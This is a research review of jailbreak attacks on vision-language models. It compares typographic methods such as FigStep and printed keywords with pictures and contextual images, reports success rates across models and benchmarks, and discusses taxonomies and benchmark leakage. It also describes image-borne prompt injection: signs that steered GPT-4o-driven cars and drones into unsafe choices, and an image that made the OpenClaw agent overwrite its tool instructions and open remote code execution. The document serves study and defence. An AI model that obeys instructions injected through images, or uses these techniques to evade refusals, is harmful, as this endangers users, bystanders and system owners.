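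Putting the harmful words in an image did not by itself make the attack work. When the image showed the plain question and the text asked the model to answer it, LLaVA-1.5 answered none of the 50 questions. Gong and colleagues think that a direct question triggers refusals more easily than a list to complete. That is plausible, and the all-text results on LLaVA-1.5 also suggest it, but this comparison can't establish it because the failed attack differed from FigStep in both its image and its text prompt. The results also group refusals with confused replies, so some of the 50 failures may not have been refusals.

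MiniGPT-4 did not follow the same pattern. It answered 34% of requests from the image alone and 26% when the image contained the plain question, both higher than the 18% for typed questions. Only the full attack had a similar effect on all three models.

The attack also depends on the model's ability to read the image. Gong and colleagues tried two other kinds of image containing the request, using an automated judge that gave lower rates than their human judges. The attack's success rate fell from 72% to 68% and 64% on LLaVA-1.5, and from 72% to 46% and 22% on MiniGPT-4. Three rewordings of the text prompt made less difference, lowering the rate by at most 12 percentage points on any of the three models. A model that reads better can therefore be more vulnerable to a typographic jailbreak, even though the larger language models that read better also tend to resist misleading labels.

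### Harmful and harmless requests overlap once typeset

Gong and colleagues looked inside the models to find out why the printed request avoids refusal. They had GPT-4 write 50 harmless questions each on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, to compare with the 50 harmful questions on each topic. They put every question into three formats: a plain text question, the all-text version of the attack, and FigStep. They then took the vector from the model's last layer for each input and plotted the vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep vectors that are close together in the model close together on the plot.

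In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when they were asked entirely in text, but the groups overlapped with FigStep. Gong and colleagues take this as support for their view that connector training carries over meaning but not safety behaviour.

The plots are weaker evidence than the success rates. FigStep uses the same text prompt and image layout for every request, so the inputs would look more alike whether or not safety was involved. A t-SNE plot also discards most of the dimensions, so two groups that overlap on it may still be separable in the full vectors. The models gave detailed answers about the printed subject, so they must have represented that subject somewhere. A better test would train a classifier on the full vectors to see whether it can separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

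CogVLM does not fit the explanation, because its harmful and harmless questions overlapped in all three formats, including plain text. Gong and colleagues suggest that the overlap occurs because CogVLM's visual and language components are more tightly connected, but they did not test this.

### Commands that compete with the user

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker controls only something the model looks at, such as a web page, a shared picture or a road sign, and plants a command there. Gong and colleagues describe the relationship between the injected command and the user's prompt as a "power struggle", because the two contain different instructions. In FigStep the two work together, because the text prompt tells the model to carry out the task in the image.

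Injected commands are a particular problem for agents, models that take actions such as clicking buttons or running programs. Some web agents receive a page only as a screenshot. *SnapGuard* (2026) describes how an attacker can write instructions into the page that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary content.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed signs could mislead a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its path. GPT-4o chose the driving command from the car's camera images. Without a sign, it wrongly told the car to go forward in 4% of cases. A sign telling the car to proceed raised this to 88% when it was attached to the other vehicle and 93% when it stood to the side. On InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the vehicle and 42% with it to the side. In one response, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide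 with something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think moving was safe.

GPT-4o may thus have used the sign as information about the road rather than simply obeying it. Some other tests by Burbano and colleagues are even closer to misleading labels. In a flight simulator, they put a sign on a debris-covered roof stating that it was safe to land there. The drone chose that roof in 92% of runs, but without the sign it always chose the clear roof. In a search for a missing patrol car, they put the police department's name on a civilian car, and the model identified it as the police vehicle. Neither sign contained an order, so the boundary between a false label and a command is not always clear.

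Plain signs often failed. In one driving example, the model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to proceed, but obeyed the sign after the researchers changed its colours. In the landing task, signs with well-chosen words in a plain style succeeded 25.5% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 72.8% after the researchers also optimised the signs' appearance. The high success rates on robots come from signs developed through repeated testing.

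Commands in images have also been less effective against recent commercial models when the user has a real task. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ordinary requests, such as extracting a field from a form, with images that contained unrelated instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the model revealed private information or made the exact tool call the attacker wanted. (A tool call is a structured command that lets a model run a program or change a file.) Earlier methods of writing instructions in images succeeded at most 18% of the time on the commercial models, and gradient-based images developed on other models never worked. A new attack that adapted its wording to the target succeeded at least 47% of the time on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than 82% of the time on three open models.

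They also tried the attack on OpenClaw, an agent they had connected to a public Discord channel. An image from an untrusted user got the agent to overwrite a file of instructions about its tools, which later let the attacker run code on the owner's server.

Part of the difficulty is that a tool call must be exact, and one misspelled function name can make it fail. The command also has to compete with the user's request. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may treat text in images as data rather than instructions, perhaps because their training includes fewer instructions in image form. A typographic jailbreak avoids this obstacle. In FigStep, the user's own prompt tells the model to act on the printed words, so the two don't compete.

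## What separates the two attacks, and the cases in between

A query-related image depicts the harmful subject, while a typographic attack presents it as written text. Most other differences follow from this, including which abilities the model needs and which tools can detect the attack. Images are harder to classify when they contain both a picture and writing, or when they only hint at their subject.

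### Tests for telling them apart

Covering the writing in an image can show whether the writing or the pictured object conveys the subject of the request. Suppose a user types "How do I make the item in this picture?" and attaches a photograph of [restricted item]. Covering any stray writing in the photograph doesn't remove the subject, because the item is still visible. If the image is just the words "[restricted item]" on a white background, covering the words does remove it. Westerhoff and colleagues used the same kind of control for misleading labels by covering the writing on their sticky notes.

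The photograph works only if the model recognises the item, whereas the printed words work if the model can read them, even if it doesn't know what the item looks like. *StructBreak* (2026), a paper on a different kind of jailbreak, describes FigStep as exploiting models' unreliable reading, and attributes its lower success on newer models such as GPT-5 partly to better reading. But FigStep depends on the model reading the request correctly, so better reading seems unlikely to weaken it. The paper's other explanation, that developers have added targeted defences, seems more likely.

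The two attacks also differ in how precisely the image specifies the request. A photograph may not show which variety of the item the user means, and it doesn't show whether the user wants to make, buy or repair it. A printed keyword names the item, but the text prompt must still supply the verb. FigStep's heading, "Steps to make [restricted item]", includes both the item and the verb.

When an image is vague, it can be hard to tell whether the model answered the intended question. Three models judged the responses to Azulay and colleagues' attacks, labelling each one a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or compliance. They agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations. Of the disagreements, 35.4% were between misunderstanding and compliance, and only 3.8% were between refusal and compliance.

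The two attacks cannbe distinguished by what remains in the text, because a photograph and a printed keyword can each be paired with either explicit or implicit text. A fair comparison should therefore use the same text condition for both attacks, but even identical wording can favour one of them. In MM-SafetyBench, Liu and colleagues used the same reworded question for pictures and printed keywords. The question refers to a phrase in the image, but the Stable Diffusion picture contains no phrase, and a model may fail for that reason alone.

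Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which extracts text from images, can help distinguish the attacks without a VLM. It should return the whole heading from FigStep's image, and an ordinary text filter could then check that heading. It should return the item's name from an image of a printed keyword, and nothing from a photograph without writing, even if the item is obvious.

The OCR test is less reliable when the writing is hard to read. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) varies the font size and visual appearance of printed jailbreak prompts, and *The Great Contradiction Showdown* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) blends words into a generated picture. If a VLM can read words that the OCR software misses, the attack is still typographic, though a filter that relies on the software would miss it.

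### Why some subjects are easier to write than to depict

Text can name an act or an idea, such as "fraud" or "privacy violation", as easily as it can name a weapon. A picture can show only what is visible, and what makes an act fraudulent usually isn't. Two people signing a contract look the same whether the sale is honest or one of them is lying about what is for sale. Similarly, a photograph of someone at home may violate their privacy, depending on whether they agreed to it and who sees it.

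A weapon often has a characteristic shape, so a picture can identify its general type almost as well as a name can. Abstract subjects need conventional images, such as a hooded figure at a keyboard for computer crime. That figure could also illustrate identity theft or an advertisement for security software, so the text prompt would have to narrow down the meaning.

If this explanation is right, pictures should fall furthest behind printed keywords on abstract topics. Liu and colleagues' results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 support this only weakly. Keywords succeeded more often than pictures by 53 percentage points on fraud and 42 on privacy violation, but also by 40 on physical harm, which should include more subjects that are easy to depict. The question referred to a phrase, which may have held pictures back on all three topics. Each topic also mixes concrete and abstract subjects. A better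 test would rate how easy each key phrase is to depict and pair each kind of image with a question that describes it correctly.

### The borderline cases

The table applies the tests to five kinds of image. The last column gives the most accurate description of each.

| Image | What conveys the subject | What OCR should find | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed keyword | Words | The subject's name | Keyword typography |
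| Picture with the keyword beneath it | Picture and words | The subject's name | Combined image |
| Photograph of a labelled product | The product, its label or both | The label | Usually a combined image |
| Book cover with a replaced title | Design and any remaining clues | A harmless title | Contextual image |
| Blank image | Nothing in the image | Nothing | Control |

Liu and colleagues call the printed keyword "query-relevant", which is right in the sense that their first experiment compared images related to the question with unrelated ones, and the name of an item is related to a question about it. The keyword is also typographic, because that term describes how an image conveys its content rather than how it relates to the question. Papers that use "query-relevant" as the opposite of "typographic" cause confusion, since the term then seems to refer only to pictures.

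The covering test is inconclusive for a picture with a keyword beneath it, because the word identifies the item on its own and the picture may too. If an attack succeeds with the full image, researchers can't credit either part unless they also test each one separately. MM-SafetyBench's text prompt for these images directs the model to the phrase at the bottom, so the request would make sense without the picture. This makes the attack closer to a typographic one than it looks.

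A photograph of a labelled product can work in the same way, even though nobody added the label for the attack. The label may be unnecessary if [restricted item] has a distinctive shape, but if it is a white powder in a plain jar, only the label identifies it, and the photograph works as keyword typography. The label matches the object, unlike the misleading labels that make CLIP misidentify a picture. Web images often contain writing, so researchers who want to test pictures alone should check for it.

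The book cover is harder to classify because the harmful word appears in neither the image nor the question. Azulay and colleagues replaced that word but kept the lettering, layout and artwork, so that a model familiar with the book could infer the original title. They altered film posters, institutional signs and headlines in the same way. OCR would find only the harmless replacement and the other words on the cover, though an author's name or the rest of the title could still identify the book. The attack can therefore require a model to read the text, recognise the design and recall the original.

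The image of a book is closer to a query-related image than to typography, because no legible word states the harmful subject. But the model has to infer that subject from what it learned about the book in training. "Contextual image" is a more accurate name, and it also fits the scene in which a banana replaces the harmful object. Azulay and colleagues' symbol code also falls between the two attacks. Its written key mixes the request's words with decoys, so OCR can extract them, but only the symbols show which words to use and in what order.

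A blank image conveys nothing, so it is neither a query-related image nor a typographic attack, and any harmful request must be in the text. *Immune* (2024), a paper on a defence, classes jailbreak prompts paired with blank images as "text-based" attacks. It uses the same label when the image is a photograph or a Stable Diffusion picture, because the prompts were originally jailbreaks for text-only models. That is reasonable for testing those prompts, but the label makes it hard to tell whether a related picture adds anything to the attack. A blank image is most useful as a control, and *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a baseline.

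### How papers group the attacks

Many papers put pictures and printed words in one category and gradient-based images in another. *AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls the first category "structure-based" and the second "perturbation-based", and separates them because they need different defences. Purifiers, which try to remove an attacker's small pixel changes, can work against gradient-based images. They do much less against a recognisable picture or a legible sentence, whose meaning doesn't depend on small pixel changes. *AdaShield*'s defence is a prompt that tells the model to check the image for harmful text and harmful items.

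This grouping is less useful for deciding whether to use an OCR filter, which could catch a printed request but would miss a photograph of the item. Some attacks belong in both categories. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds a hybrid category for HADES, which combines a harmful picture with gradient-based changes.

Weng and colleagues make a similar division between "generation-based" and "optimization-based" attacks, but count HADES as generation-based. Their division is practical for building a benchmark because generation-based attacks make an image from a harmful question alone, while optimization-based attacks also need a starting image to modify. But taken literally, "generation-based" excludes the photographs from Google that Liu and colleagues used in their first experiment.

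The three generation-based attacks in *MMJ-Bench* are FigStep, HADES and MM-SafetyBench's combined image. All three use printed words, so the results for this category provide no evidence about attacks that use pictures alone.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods more finely, into gradient-based attacks, attacks that rely on the model reading words in an image, query-relevant images from text-to-image generators, and hybrids. This is the most useful of these groupings for studying how an image conveys a request. The paper's own attack shows why gradient-based images need their own category. It modifies a photograph of a panda and uses it with questions on many harmful subjects, so the picture's visible content can't be what conveys the request.

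Xu and colleagues call attacks that rely on the model reading text in an image "visual prompt injections". *Reading Between the Pixels* similarly uses "typographic prompt injection" for a printed jailbreak that the user asks the model to follow. These names make it harder to tell jailbreaks from injected commands. Liu and colleagues' survey of attacks on large vision-language models lists FigStep and MM-SafetyBench under both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

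Papers also differ in what they call "typographic". *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending against typographic attacks, uses the word for misleading labels, printed harmful requests and commands that replace the user's task. This broad use suits a defence against any misuse of writing in images. *StructBreak* divides existing multimodal jailbreaks mainly into typographic attacks and pixel perturbations, so an ordinary picture of [restricted item] has no obvious category. Azulay and colleagues describe MM-SafetyBench as a test of typographic attacks, although they report results separately for its pictures, printed keywords and images that combine the two.

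In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) instead sort attacks by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a model give wrong answers, elicit forbidden ones, take control of its behaviour or corrupt its training. They argue that sorting by type of input would split up related attacks. It would also separate few of the works they tabulate, since 58 of the 65 involve images or video.

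Their approach distinguishes a misleading label from a jailbreak even when both consist of printed words. It is less helpful for comparing ways to carry out the same jailbreak, because it puts printed requests, gradient-based images and the realistic scenes of Miao and colleagues in one subcategory, for jailbreaks that combine several types of input.

### Naming attacks by what conveys the subject

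No single grouping suits every purpose, as *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) notes about its own taxonomy. For comparing pictures with writing, it is clearest to name an attack by what conveys the harmful subject, and to keep "query-related image" for pictures that do not spell out the subject in words. Images that combine pictures and writing need their own name, and the text condition needs a separate label because it can vary independently of the image.

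The strongest reason for this usage is that the more successful attack differs between models. Printed keywords succeeded more often than pictures on LLaVA-1.5, but pictures succeeded more often on all six newer models that Azulay and colleagues tested. A single "query-relevant" or "structure-based" score would hide that reversal.

The distinction may matter less inside the model, because some CLIP neurons respond to both pictures and writing. *QuISE* also cites research that links misleading labels to the mixing of written and visual concepts in the encoder. The model may therefore end up representing the two attacks in partly similar ways. But the input still determines whether the model must read the subject or recognise it, and whether OCR can extract it. Researchers can also check the input without access to the model's activations.

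Older results are harder to classify this way because papers often label the MM-SafetyBench attack only "QR" or "QueryRelated". The accompanying text prompt can help identify the type of image used. For example, a prompt in Wang and colleagues' *AdaShield* refers to a phrase at the bottom of the image, wording that MM-SafetyBench uses only for combined images.

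## Which attack succeeds more often

Which attack succeeds more often depends on the model. On open models from 2023, printed keywords succeeded far more often than pictures when the text prompt omitted the harmful term, and about as often when the prompt included it. On six models from late 2025 and early 2026, pictures succeeded more often than keywords. FigStep, which prints the whole request, was the most successful image attack on some models and among the least successful on others.

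The evidence comes from four research groups that used different questions, judges and numbers of attempts. Success rates are therefore much easier to compare within one experiment than across papers.

### Pictures and keywords in 2023

Liu and colleagues compared the image types in MM-SafetyBench on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on MiniGPT-4. Each model received the original questions with no image, and the reworded questions with a picture, a printed keyword, or an image combining both. GPT-4 judged the responses. Three engineers also judged responses, and Liu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did about as well as the engineers.

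| Model | Scenarios | Text only | Picture | Keyword | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | All 13 | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Eight | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | All 13 | 44.6% | 45.2% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Eight | 15.6% | 16.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | All 13 | 36.1% | 36.9% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Eight | 0.7% | 6.5% | 17.3% | 17.9% |

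The rows for eight scenarios are new averages of Liu and colleagues' results, without the two political and three professional-advice scenarios. In those five, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 gave "unsafe" answers to 88.4% of plain text questions on average. They dominate its text-only average:

(8 × 11.4% + 5 × 88.4%) ÷ 13 = 41.0%

The five scenarios account for 34 of the 41 points. An attack can't raise the rate much in them, so including them hides most of the keywords' effect. Keywords succeeded almost five times as often as plain text in the other eight scenarios, but less than twice as often across all 13. Their lead over pictures was 39 percentage points in those eight, compared with 26 across all 13.

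Attacks with images succeeded only slightly more often than plain text on both LLaVA models, and the images may not explain the difference, because the wording of the questions also changed. The text-only rates for LLaVA-1.5 are also odd. The 7B model's rate for malware is 26.32%, which would be 11.6 of the benchmark's 44 malware questions, whereas the rates with images match whole numbers of questions. The researchers may have averaged several text-only runs or used a different set of questions for them.

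The comparison between pictures and keywords is more reliable because both used the same text. Converted back into counts, the 7B model's results on the eight scenarios are 154 successful attacks out of 972 questions for pictures, 523 for keywords and 525 for combined images. Placing a picture above the keyword raised the total by two. However, the shared text favoured keywords because it described the image as showing a phrase.

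MiniGPT-4 was harder to attack with any of the images, but keywords still succeeded more often than pictures. Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 41.8% for pictures over all 13 scenarios, but their 13 individual rates average 36.9%. They cite the higher figure as evidence that pictures work better on MiniGPT-4 than on LLaVA-1.5. Over all 13 scenarios, the corrected gain over plain text is only 0.8 points. Over the eight scenarios, it is 5.8 points, slightly more than the 4.7 on the smaller LLaVA-1.5.

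### FigStep and the other image attacks

Gong and colleagues tried several image attacks on the 150 questions, 50 on each of three topics, that the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 had never answered when asked in plain text. The table gives the share of questions on which each attack succeeded at least once in five tries, as judged by humans.

| Attack | Illegal activity | Hate speech | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
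| "Query-relevant" images | 38% | 22% | 38% |
| Keyword typography | 28% | 18% | 30% |
| Visual-RolePlay | 14% | 2% | 8% |
| FigStep | 82% | 38% | 86% |
| Keyword typography, ten more text prompts | 64% | 42% | 76% |
| FigStep, ten more text prompts | 100% | 76% | 98% |

FigStep succeeded on 103 of the 150 questions and the "query-relevant" attack on 49. This doesn't clearly show that typography works better than pictures, because two of MM-SafetyBench's three image types contain printed keywords and Gong and colleagues do not specify which type they used.

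One proposed explanation for keyword typography's low rate is that it prints only a word or phrase, whereas FigStep prints an entire instruction. That can't be the whole reason, because Visual-RolePlay also prints the entire request, below its portrait, and had the lowest rates in the table. FigStep's ablation suggests that the unfinished list and the instruction to complete it also matter.

The text prompts also made a large difference. When Gong and colleagues added ten rewordings of the prompt that accompanied the printed keyword, the attack succeeded on 91 questions, up from 38 and close to FigStep's original 103. Some of this increase comes from the additional attempts, but it also shows that a weak result for one image type can depend heavily on the effort put into its text prompt.

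### When the text still states the request

*MM-SafetyBench* and *FigStep* both tested images that had to supply something missing from the text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) compared images containing pictures, keywords or both, in the explicit text condition. Its three main models date from 2023. They are LLaVA-1.5; ShareGPT4V, a related model trained on more detailed captions; and InternVL-Chat, a larger open model.

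Each model had one attempt per request and always chose its most probable next token, up to 128 tokens. The researchers used three judges: a list of refusal phrases and two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. An attack counted as successful if at least two of the three marked the response as harmful.

| Dataset | Model | Picture | Keyword | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 77.3% | 73.7% | 84.9% |
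| HADES | ShareGPT4V 7B | 58.1% | 55.1% | 71.7% |
| HADES | InternVL-Chat 19B | 38.9% | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| MM-SafetyBench | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 80.6% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| MM-SafetyBench | ShareGPT4V 7B | 64.3% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | InternVL-Chat 19B | 71.7% | 67.9% | 73.1% |
| RedTeam-2K | LLaVA-1.5 7B | 39.3% | 37.6% | 49.8% |
| RedTeam-2K | ShareGPT4V 7B | 28.8% | 29.4% | 39.2% |
| RedTeam-2K | InternVL-Chat 19B | 30.2% | 32.2% | 43.6% |

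The success rates of pictures and keywords were within four points of each other in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was InternVL-Chat on HADES, where the rate for pictures was 14 points higher. When the text already contained the request, it made little difference on these models whether the image depicted the subject or spelled it out.

Images that combined a picture with a printed keyword did best in eight of the nine comparisons, often by about ten points. The exception was again InternVL-Chat on HADES, where the combined image did worse than the picture alone. The printed word may have made that model more likely to refuse, but the experiment did not test this. In the 2023 test on LLaVA-1.5, however, adding a picture to the keyword had almost no effect.

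The same paper also ran combined images in the implicit text condition on two of the datasets:

| Model | HADES, explicit | HADES, implicit | MM-SafetyBench, explicit | MM-SafetyBench, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 84.9% | 67.0% | 81.4% | 67.2% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 71.7% | 66.8% | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 19B | 31.7% | 67.7% | 73.1% | 47.7% |

Removing the harmful term from the text lowered the success rate in five of the six comparisons, probably because the models rarely refused the explicit requests, so hiding the term mainly made the requests harder to understand. In the sixth, InternVL-Chat resisted the explicit HADES requests, and the success rate more than doubled when the term was moved out of the text. Li and colleagues found the same contrast between LLaVA-1.5 and Gemini Pro Vision when they built HADES.

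Changing the text condition moved InternVL-Chat's attack success rate on HADES by 36 points, while image types differed by at most 14 points in the explicit condition. A paper that compares a picture in one text condition with a keyword in the other could therefore produce almost any ranking.

### Newer models

In May 2026, Azulay and colleagues tested the older attacks and their own on six newer models, using the same HarmBench requests and three judges. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts succeeded.

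| Model | Picture | Keyword | Combined | FigStep | HADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.3% | 37.7% | 60.8% | 11.3% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 48.7% | 33.3% | 44.6% | 49.1% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.2% | 11.9% | 20.3% | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.8% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 5.0% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 45.9% | 9.0% |

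Pictures succeeded more often than printed keywords on all six models, the reverse of the 2023 result. The lead was 10 to 19 percentage points on Gemini 3 Flash and the two Qwen models, which is probably too large to be chance. On the other three models, the lead was only a few of the 159 HarmBench requests: about eight on GPT-5.2, four on Gemini 3.1 Pro and two on Claude Haiku 4.5. Those three leads would mean little on their own, but they are in the same direction as the larger ones.

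Adding the keyword below the picture no longer helped the attack reliably. These combined images succeeded more often than pictures alone on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B, but less often on the other four models.

FigStep's success rate varied most across models. It succeeded on 45.9% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, seven times the rate for pictures, but on only 3.8% of requests to GPT-5.2. Within the Qwen3-VL family, it succeeded on 49.1% of requests to the larger model and 11.3% of requests to the smaller one. For their own attacks, Azulay and colleagues report how often models refused or misunderstood the request, but they give no such breakdown for older attacks such as FigStep. FigStep's low rates could therefore mean that models refused the requests or that they didn't understand them.

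These figures are more useful for comparing image types on one model than for judging which model is safest. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also two of the three judges, so each helped to grade its own responses. The five attempts also had strangely uneven effects. On Qwen3-VL-32B, they raised the success rate for pictures from 41.1% to 56.3%. On Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rates for pictures, keywords and combined images did not change, even though FigStep's rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33.0% to 45.9%. With one attempt, pictures still succeeded more often than keywords on all six models, by 1 to 10 percentage points.

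Azulay and colleagues' own attacks succeeded more often on most of these models. Their symbol code worked for 97.5% of requests on Gemini 3 Flash and more than 86% on both Qwen models. Their altered book covers and signs worked for 48.6% of requests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.4% on GPT-5.2, compared with 7.6% and 10.8% for ordinary pictures. The rates for altered covers and signs may be too high, because the paper's appendix counts partial answers as successes for this attack, while the main text counts only full answers. On Claude Haiku 4.5, none of the new attacks succeeded as often as FigStep, which was then more than two years old.

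Azulay and colleagues removed the harmful terms from the text for their own attacks, but neither their paper nor its appendix gives the text prompts they used with the older attacks' images. If they used MM-SafetyBench's original prompts, the text told the models to look for a phrase even when the image was a picture rather than a phrase. If they left the full request in the text, their comparison is closer to the explicit one on the 2023 models, where pictures and keywords nearly tied.

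The 2026 representation-shift experiments show why this matters. They include three generations of small Qwen models, tested only with combined images and explicit text:

| Model | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | RedTeam-2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 14.9% | 20.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.1% | 17.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.4% | 6.0% | 7.0% |

Each of the three generations was more resistant than the one before, and all were far more resistant than LLaVA-1.5. But in Azulay and colleagues' test, combined images succeeded against Qwen3-VL-32B on 45.3% of requests with a single attempt. The results may differ because the two Qwen3-VL models differ in size and the tests used different requests and judges. Azulay and colleagues also hid the harmful term from the text, which may have contributed because it would have removed the cue that these models had learned to refuse. Neither rate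 represents Qwen3-VL as a whole.

OpenAI's models also seem to have become more resistant to FigStep, although the evidence is indirect. In Gong and colleagues' tests, FigStep succeeded on 34% of questions on GPT-4V, with ten attempts each, and on 48% on GPT-4o. On GPT-5.2, it succeeded on only 3.8% of HarmBench requests. Part of the difference comes from how success was judged. On LLaVA-1.5, Gong and colleagues' human judges counted 92% of FigStep attacks as successful, while an automated judge counted 72%. A gap of that size could exaggerate the decline but probably couldn't explain all of it.

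### Did keywords lead because they supplied a missing term?

One explanation for the 2023 result is that LLaVA-1.5 could not work out the missing term from a picture but could read it when it was printed. This is an inference from the experiments above, and none of the four groups tested it directly. If it is correct, keywords should lose most of their advantage when the text already contains the term.

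The results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on MM-SafetyBench fit that prediction:

| Text condition | Judge | Picture | Keyword | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit (2023) | GPT-4 | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |
| Implicit (2026) | Vote of three judges | Not tested | Not tested | 67.2% |
| Explicit (2026) | Vote of three judges | 80.6% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Between the 2023 implicit test and the 2026 explicit test, the success rate rose by 35 points for pictures and only 8 for keywords, which eliminated the 26-point lead keywords had held. The judges also changed, but that is unlikely to account for most of the rise for pictures. Combined images in the implicit condition scored 72.1% with GPT-4 as the judge and 67.2% with a vote of three judges, although the two judging methods could disagree more about pictures than about combined images.

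Liu and colleagues' results for individual scenarios show the same pattern. On the larger LLaVA-1.5, the success rate for malware questions fell from 32.1% with plain text to 11.4% with pictures, but rose to 59.1% with keywords. Malware has no obvious appearance, so the model may have answered a question about whatever the picture showed. For pornography questions, pictures also lowered the rate, from 24.3% to 13.8%, while keywords raised it to 49.5%. The text-only baseline is uncertain, which weakens the comparisons with plain text but not the comparison between pictures and keywords.

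This explanation is uncertain because restoring the original question also removed the misleading sentence about a phrase in the image. Some pictures may have failed in 2023 because LLaVA-1.5 did not recognise the subject, and others because it looked for words that were not there. The model lacked the term in both cases, but only the first would be a weakness in its vision. The existing results cannot distinguish between the two causes.

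Better recognition could also explain why pictures came to work as well as printed words on newer models, but not why they now work better. A model that understands both images perfectly would receive the same request from each, so the two attacks should succeed equally often. Something else must make the printed words less effective. Developers may have trained newer models to treat harmful words in images as they treat harmful words in text, while giving less attention to pictures. This would fit earlier evidence, cited by Azulay and colleagues, that typographic attacks are losing effectiveness against leading models. FigStep's high success rates on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B show that any such training has not stopped every attack that uses printed words.

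To settle the question, researchers would need to test pictures and keywords on the same new model in both text conditions, with prompts that correctly describe each kind of image. They could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, to name the subject of each picture. If pictures still succeed more often than keywords on the subjects the model names correctly, the difference must come from how it responds to the two kinds of image, not from whether it understands them.

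## Whether the tests measure the image at all

A model can pass an image-safety test without using the image. If the text reads "How do I make [restricted item]?", the model may refuse because of those words alone. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, found this problem in most of the multimodal safety benchmarks they examined. They call it visual safety information leakage, meaning that the text already states the danger that the image is supposed to supply.

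### How often the text is enough

Let T be the text, I the image and J a safety judge that labels an input "safe" or "unsafe". A harmful pair has leakage if

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

In other words, the judge gives the same verdict with the image as without it. Hu and colleagues ran this test on four datasets, first with a version of Llama Guard that accepts images and then with GPT-4o. The last two columns show the share of all pairs that the judge labeled unsafe only when it had the image.

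| Dataset | Unsafe pairs (Llama Guard) | Unsafe only with image (Llama Guard) | Unsafe only with image (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 0.40% | 4.95% |
| JailBreakV, original queries | 65.36% | 0.36% | 3.57% |
| HarmBench, image subset | 30.91% | 0.91% | 4.36% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 0.27% | 0.00% |

When Llama Guard was the judge, the image changed the verdict in only about seven of 2,000 pairs. But Llama Guard is a poor judge here because it mostly misses dangers that only the image reveals. In a separate check on pairs without leakage, it recognised five of 100 unsafe responses, while GPT-4o recognised 84. The GPT-4o figures are more believable, and they still imply that over 90% of the harmful pairs in each dataset were harmful as text alone.

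SafeBench is Gong and colleagues' question set for FigStep, but the result does not apply to FigStep itself. FigStep's text prompt never changes, so a judge reading only the text should give every pair the same verdict. In Hu and colleagues' test, the judge called the text unsafe for 54.4% of pairs, and their SafeBench examples repeat the image's printed request in the text. They seem to have tested the images with the questions also typed in the text prompt.

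### Keeping the danger out of the text

VLSBench contains 2,241 image-text pairs in which harmless-sounding text becomes dangerous when combined with its image. For example, a picture of [restricted item] might come with a question about getting quick results from "this equipment".

Hu and colleagues started with harmful questions. GPT-4o wrote some of them, along with image descriptions, from a list of dangerous objects and situations. Another model wrote the rest about existing images. GPT-4o then reworded each question to hide the danger and discarded any that were still harmful or had lost their meaning. Stable Diffusion generated images from the descriptions, and a VLM checked them and requested changes for up to three rounds. GPT-4o and human reviewers then removed question-image pairs that were mismatched or harmless.

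GPT-4o also judged the results. A response counted as safe if it refused or gave a suitable warning.

| Model | Refused | Warned | Total safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 1.1% | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.2% | 16.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 11.0% | 15.3% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.3% | 48.4% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.3% | 79.4% | 94.7% |

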